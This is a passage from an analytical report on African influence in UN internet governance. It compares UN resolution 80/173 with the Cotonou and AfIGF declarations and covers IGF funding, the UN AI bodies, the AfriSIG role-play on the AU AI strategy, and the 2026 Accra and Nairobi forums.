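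### Testing ECA's claim

ECA's claim covers the Cotonou Declaration and the 2025 AfIGF Declaration. The table compares the main requests and commitments in both declarations with the text of the resolution, whose paragraph numbers are in brackets.

| African request or commitment | Declaration | Resolution 80/173 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years for the UN IGF and other WSIS processes | Cotonou | Permanent UN IGF (99), annual WSIS Forum (110), WSIS review in 2035 (127) | Yes, and more |
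| A permanent UN IGF with secure funding | AfIGF | Permanence (99), with a funding proposal to follow (103) | Partly |
| Support for national and subregional forums | AfIGF | Support through the UN IGF and its secretariat (102, 103) | Yes, but no budget |
| Alignment of WSIS with the Compact | Both | Joint road map (122) | Yes |
| AI skills | Both | Partnerships, fellowship and research programmes (85, 86) | Largely |
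| Harmonised AI regulation in Africa | AfIGF | General support for regional efforts on regulation (50) | Partly |
| Mobile data 30% to 50% cheaper by 2030 | Cotonou | Affordable entry-level broadband, without a figure (27) | Partly |
| Reliable electricity | Both | A mention of energy access and affordability (43) | Barely |
| Manufacture of digital equipment in Africa | Cotonou | Nothing | No |
| A stable AFRINIC | AfIGF | Nothing | No |

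The word "fully" is therefore wrong, although the resolution covers much of what the two declarations say about the UN. Many of the gaps arise because African participants were writing about tasks for African institutions, such as resolving AFRINIC's leadership disputes, which a UN resolution on the information society was unlikely to settle.

The resolution's treatment of minerals is harder to excuse. Governments in Cotonou had raised the security and environmental problems of mining the materials used in digital equipment. The Zero Draft referred to human rights abuses, dangerous working conditions and civil conflict associated with such mining, and Research ICT Africa wanted to strengthen that reference. In the resolution, governments recognise the need to use critical minerals sustainably and note the importance of "responsible mining and processing practices", but do not mention those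 abuses.

Even where the texts match, the African declarations may not have caused the wording, because many others also wanted a permanent UN IGF. In June 2025 the forum's Leadership Panel, which the Secretary-General appoints, pressed for permanence, sustainable funding and a stronger secretariat, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event*. The AfIGF made much the same request, and both may have come from a wider campaign.

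The AfIGF's declaration preceded the Zero Draft by three months, so it could have influenced the co-facilitators. ECA's influence is harder to establish. In the headline of its announcement, ECA credited "ECA's advocacy" with strengthening the forum's mandate, but governments gave the forum more than Seck had requested in June.

Other matches have older origins. The AI training provisions largely follow the Compact, and UN resolutions routinely list African countries among those needing particular attention. The preamble to resolution 80/173 names the UN IGF in Norway and the WSIS+20 Forum among the meetings that governments built on. It does not name the meetings in Cotonou or Dar es Salaam, which could be covered only by the phrase "other international and regional conferences".

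Better evidence of influence would be an African amendment followed by a matching change in the next draft. The closest example is a minor one, about the WSIS Prizes for digital development projects. Governments in Cotonou praised the prizes in May 2025. The African Telecommunications Union later pointed out that the Zero Draft did not mention them and asked for an explicit reference. In paragraph 107 of the final resolution, governments commend the ITU for establishing them, although other delegations may have asked for the same thing and the ITU had its own interest in the reference.

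## A permanent forum, new UN bodies on AI and African representation in 2026

Nearly a year after the General Assembly made the UN IGF permanent, donors still pay for most of it. The forum no longer depends on governments renewing its mandate, but its income is hardly more certain than before.

### Money and staff

On 14 and 15 April 2026, UN DESA, the department that houses the forum's secretariat, brought experts from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community to New York to discuss the forum's new mandate. According to *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), UN DESA's summary of the points on which they broadly agreed, support from the UN's regular budget is "expected to be partial". Voluntary contributions will still cover most spending on staff, premises and activities. The experts wanted the UN to explain this clearly to the forum's participants,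 presumably because many had taken "permanent" to mean "funded". The summary doesn't give the amount of regular-budget support or the number of new posts.

In 2025, the last year of the old mandate, donors gave the forum's trust fund $2.42 million, according to the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026). The fund spent $1.90 million, including $1.17 million on staff and $377,000 on travel. The UN charged $219,000 for overheads, more than twice the $93,000 the fund paid out in transfers and grants. At the end of the year it had $3.25 million available, enough for about 20 months at the same rate of spending. The forum was in no immediate danger, but a secretariat cannot easily hire permanent staff on donations that may stop.

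The largest known donation since the decision came from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* describes a one-time contribution for the secretariat's administration, training and work with governments of developing countries. The contribution equals about two-fifths of all donations in 2025 and makes the forum more dependent on an organisation whose work the forum often discusses.

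Regular UN money will be hard to get. The General Assembly made the forum permanent in the same month that it settled the UN's 2026 budget, which contained deep cuts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The United States welcomed the leaner budget and asked for further reforms and "no duplication". Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had worked to secure funding for development. African governments that want more posts for the UN IGF would have to argue for them in competition with development programmes they also want to protect.

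The permanent mandate allows the secretariat to plan further ahead. The experts in New York suggested a three-year cycle for the work that groups do between annual meetings, and an earlier start on each year's programme. They also proposed a one-year trial of "policy labs", small groups that would write short papers on emerging issues. They suggested that the forum could use a UN regional headquarters if no country offers to host an annual meeting, which could mean ECA's conference centre in Addis Ababa. The secretariat was to consult participants before turning these suggestions into a work plan.

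### Support for national and regional forums

The AfIGF and other NRIs gained more recognition than money during the year. The experts wanted the UN IGF to use NRIs to test ideas and help carry them out locally. They proposed that the global forum prepare background papers on difficult subjects for NRIs to adapt, and let NRIs request its experts as speakers. They also asked for more predictable funding and closer cooperation with the UN's regional commissions, including ECA. UN DESA did not attach a budget to these proposals.

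The amounts available are small. If the trust fund had divided its entire 2025 spending on transfers and grants equally among the 177 NRIs counted that year, each would have received just over $500. IGFSA, an association that raises money for the UN IGF and its regional counterparts, projected $50,000 for national, regional and youth forums in 2026, or less than $300 each. The Internet Society Foundation gave more to fewer recipients. According to a statement on the Internet Governance Forum website, it gave over $520,000 in 2025 to the trust fund, 37 NRIs and 25 schools of internet governance.

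Some African governments fund their national forums. In June 2026, the Gambian forum's steering committee thanked the communications ministry for creating a budget line for 2026 and 2027, according to a document published by the IGF. The organisers had still put off their large annual meeting for that cycle. A budget line is easier to plan around than a small annual grant, but it gives a ministry more power over a meeting where people are supposed to be free to criticise it.

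The AfIGF still relied on a mix of supporters in 2026. The Africa Internet Governance Forum's *Africa IGF 2026* (2026) lists Ghana's communications ministry, ECA, the African Union, UN DESA, ICANN, the Internet Society Foundation, the internet registry AFRINIC and two airlines among its partners and sponsors. UN DESA's listing is a sign of cooperation with the global forum, but there is no evidence that the department provided a regular grant.

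### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the two AI bodies promised in the Compact. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invited applications and recommended candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Secretary-General had to consider regional balance, but the resolution sets no quota for Africa.

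The panel's main task is to summarize each year the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. An African member can point out that studies of a system tested it only in English, or that evidence on jobs comes from rich countries. A member cannot speak for a government or deliver an AfIGF declaration. African members can therefore mostly influence which problems the panel treats as established, and African diplomats would still have to turn that evidence into proposals.

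Governments and other stakeholders met at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), one of AfriSIG's organisers, describes a crowded week in *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), with the dialogue overlapping the annual WSIS Forum and the AI for Good summit. Holding the three events together saved African organisations the cost of separate trips, but delegations of two or three people had to choose which sessions to miss.

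Civil society had a speaking role in the dialogue's high-level governmental segment, where APC gave a keynote address. During the week, APC's members and partners argued for human rights in AI governance, stronger rules on corporate accountability and funding for community-run networks. A coalition to which APC belongs also presented feminist principles for governing AI. At a session on measuring gender equality, an APC programme manager said that gender should be part of every digital governance process rather than a separate subject. APC is a global network, however, and its positions are not a substitute for those of African governments.

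The AfIGF has no seat on the panel and no reserved place in the dialogue. Its participants can apply for the panel as individuals, and organisations that attend the AfIGF can join the dialogue as stakeholders. An African government can also repeat an AfIGF recommendation in its own statement. The dialogue is to meet again in New York in 2027, and governments are to take its summaries into account when they review the Compact. A written African position would be most useful before the 2027 meeting.

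### AfriSIG's exercise on the Continental AI Strategy

A group of Africans negotiated a detailed text on AI as a practice exercise at AfriSIG, which brought 52 fellows to Accra from 27 October to 1 November 2026, just before the AfIGF. The fellows included regulators, judges, members of parliament, researchers, campaigners and company staff. According to APC's *AfriSIG 2026* (2026), the organisers concentrated on AI because African governments were adopting it quickly, often without enough attention to local development and human rights.

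The fellows assessed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy over five days. The organisers assigned each fellow to a stakeholder group and a role, then had the groups negotiate a text line by line. The fellows used the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, a set of questions about who benefits from AI, who bears its burdens and who decides. They adopted nine "strategic imperatives" on subjects including human rights impact assessments, fair procurement, data sovereignty, lasting finance, military AI and environmental protection.

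In APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* (2026), Yao Amevi Sossou, a fellow who also works for the West African forum's secretariat, reports as the main finding that the strategy makes strong commitments to human rights, inclusion and a fair share of AI's benefits but has few mechanisms to make them binding, fund them or enforce them. Sossou played an advocate for children and people with disabilities, and found a general promise to include "marginalised groups" of little use. A deaf child using an educational app, for example, needs an accessibility standard that the developer has to meet.

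The criticism about enforcement is a little unfair, because no continental strategy has the force of law. Sossou acknowledges this and recommends that the framework include separate guidance for assessing strategies. Binding rules would have to come from national parliaments or a treaty. The criticism about money is harder to answer, because governments can estimate costs, assign them to a ministry or donor, and publish what they have spent even if a strategy isn't binding.

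The nine imperatives came from a training exercise, so they are not the agreed position of the groups the fellows played. In another post in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* series, a fellow with a civil society background recalls playing the private sector. The fellow began to ask whether proposals were technically feasible and commercially viable, and concluded that campaigners give business interests too little recognition. Such role-play is good preparation for a real negotiation, but an actual company might have refused the text.

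APC nonetheless says the document is meant for the AfIGF and the African Union's policy review. The African Union Commission co-organises AfriSIG, so its staff already know the work, but they are not obliged to adopt it.

Participants in a real meeting had made similar requests earlier in the year. The West Africa Internet Governance Forum's *Final Communiqué* (2026), adopted in Freetown on 15 May, recommends that public bodies buying AI systems require impact assessments, tests for bias, audits and human review. It also recommends that people affected by important automated decisions have a clear way to complain. A ministry could put those conditions into its next contract without waiting for the African Union or the UN.

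### The Accra forum

The AfIGF held its fifteenth meeting in Accra from 2 to 5 November 2026, under the broad theme "Advancing Africa's Digital Future Through Innovation, Inclusion, and Trust". CADE's *AfIGF 2026 opens call for session proposals and speakers* (2026) lists AI, cybersecurity, online safety, climate change and digital sovereignty among the topics on which organisers invited proposals.

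The AI sessions included policy advocacy and academic research. Sossou took the lessons of AfriSIG to a TechHer panel on governing AI before bias becomes policy, and argued that Africa has enough principles but lacks budgets, registers of AI systems and ways to obtain redress. Adio-Adet Dinika and Imane El-Qochairi presented a research project called AI-PANAFRICANISM, according to ZeMKI (2026), the media research centre at the University of Bremen where they work.

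The organisers also scheduled the first African Judicial Dialogue on Internet Governance, a special track for judges. Judges may have to decide whether an internet shutdown was lawful or whether an automated decision violated someone's rights, often under laws that predate the technology. Their rulings can therefore affect digital policy even without a new UN text. The UN IGF also has a programme for judges, which it planned to expand in 2026.

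Another new event was a children's forum for participants aged 13 to 17. After the 2025 UN IGF, Ainembabazi's *Elevating Children's Voices and Rights in AI Design and Online Spaces* pointed out that African AI strategies largely overlook risks specific to children, and the forum responds to that gap. At that time, 36 of 55 African countries had data protection laws, few of which included provisions for children.

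On 3 November, Ghana's communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, asked African countries to coordinate their positions. "In global digital negotiations, a divided Africa is easy to ignore," he said, according to *Sam George Urges Africa to Speak With One Voice* (2026). He added that unity did not require identical policies in every country. According to *Sam George to Champion Africa’s Digital Transformation* (2026), he will chair the African Union's committee of technology ministers for two years. His term covers the UN's review of the Compact in 2027, so he could use the post to organise a common position.

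The organisers do not appear to have published a communiqué from Accra or the results of the judicial dialogue by early December, though they may still do so. Until then, diplomats who want to use the meeting's conclusions can draw on speeches and session descriptions, but have no agreed text to quote.

### Attendance, hosting and influence

Africans are well represented at the African IGF. Its 2025 meeting drew people from 49 African countries, although most took part online. Africa has also hosted the UN IGF fairly often. Nairobi will be the fourth African meeting out of 21, after Sharm el-Sheikh in 2009, Nairobi in 2011 and Addis Ababa in 2022. Neither figure measures what Africans achieved at these meetings, and attendance totals count everyone equally, whether they watched one session online or negotiated for four days.

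At CIPESA's invitation, 37 people met in Dar es Salaam on 28 May 2025 for a workshop on the WSIS+20 review. Nalwoga and Ainembabazi report that participants named a shortage of travel money, language barriers and gaps in technical knowledge as reasons why attendance does not easily lead to influence. At home, few people had heard of the review, and governments often had no effective way to coordinate their position on it.

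The participants wanted African missions in New York and Geneva to have enough expertise to influence digital policy. This may be their most useful request, because the diplomats in those missions attend the drafting sessions. Another delegation may propose new wording months after a visiting campaigner has spoken, and the mission then needs someone who understands AI. The participants also asked governments to appoint national contact points and suggested writing regional position papers before important UN meetings, which would cost far less than hosting a global conference.

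The 37 people were invited by an organisation that campaigns on these issues and are not a representative sample of the continent, but their account is credible because groups with different interests identify much the same problems. The experts at the UN meeting in April 2026 also named travel, interpretation, connectivity and institutional capacity as barriers. They proposed that the UN IGF record who speaks, how often and in what role, which would measure representation better than attendance does. Participants in the West African forum asked in May for coordinated regional positions in UN digital processes and annual reviews of progress.

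Supporters of the AfIGF see its growth as part of the solution. Registry.Africa, the registry for the .africa domain, argues that Africa already participates in making digital rules and that the question now is how it shapes them. It sees the AfIGF as central to that effort. The argument has some merit, because people who meet regularly learn the subject, get to know officials and find allies before a negotiation begins. The experts in New York similarly supported moving the UN IGF between regions because a meeting can strengthen local organisations and bring in people who could not have travelled abroad.

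Sceptics argue that seats and meetings are easy to offer because they commit nobody to anything. A government can welcome hundreds of African participants and then reject every African amendment. George's warning about division fits this view, since other delegations can ignore the AfIGF's conclusions with few political consequences if African governments do not defend them. The sceptics have the better argument about UN texts, because member states write them. But they underestimate the meetings' value as training for people who will work on those texts, or on national laws, a few years later.

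Hosting gives a government some control over the programme. Host countries organise much of the UN IGF's high-level track and its ministerial events on the day before the main meeting. The experts proposed using these for the new dialogue among governments, and recommended the example of Norway, which helped design a meeting between governments and companies in 2025. Kenya could use the same opportunity to raise financing for AI training or access to computing power with ministers, though it could not make them agree to pay.

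### The Nairobi meeting

Kenya is due to host the UN IGF from 14 to 18 December 2026, the first annual meeting since the forum became permanent. The theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility" (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2026*, 2026). APC (2026) expects more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries, in person and online. The programme includes sessions for members of parliament, judges and young people, and much of it will be relevant to African participants' work. APC plans to promote perspectives on AI from the global South, and it values the forum as one of the few places where people can openly discuss internet shutdowns and censorship.

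Organisers expect AI governance to be prominent at the 2026 IGF, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF* (2026). But the deadline for proposing sessions was 31 July, three months before the AfIGF met. Participants in Accra could prepare speakers for sessions the UN IGF had already chosen, but could not propose new ones based on their conclusions. The three-week minimum gap between the two forums leaves time only to deliver a report. Holding the African meeting in May, as Tanzania did in 2025, would solve this problem in years when the UN IGF takes place in December.
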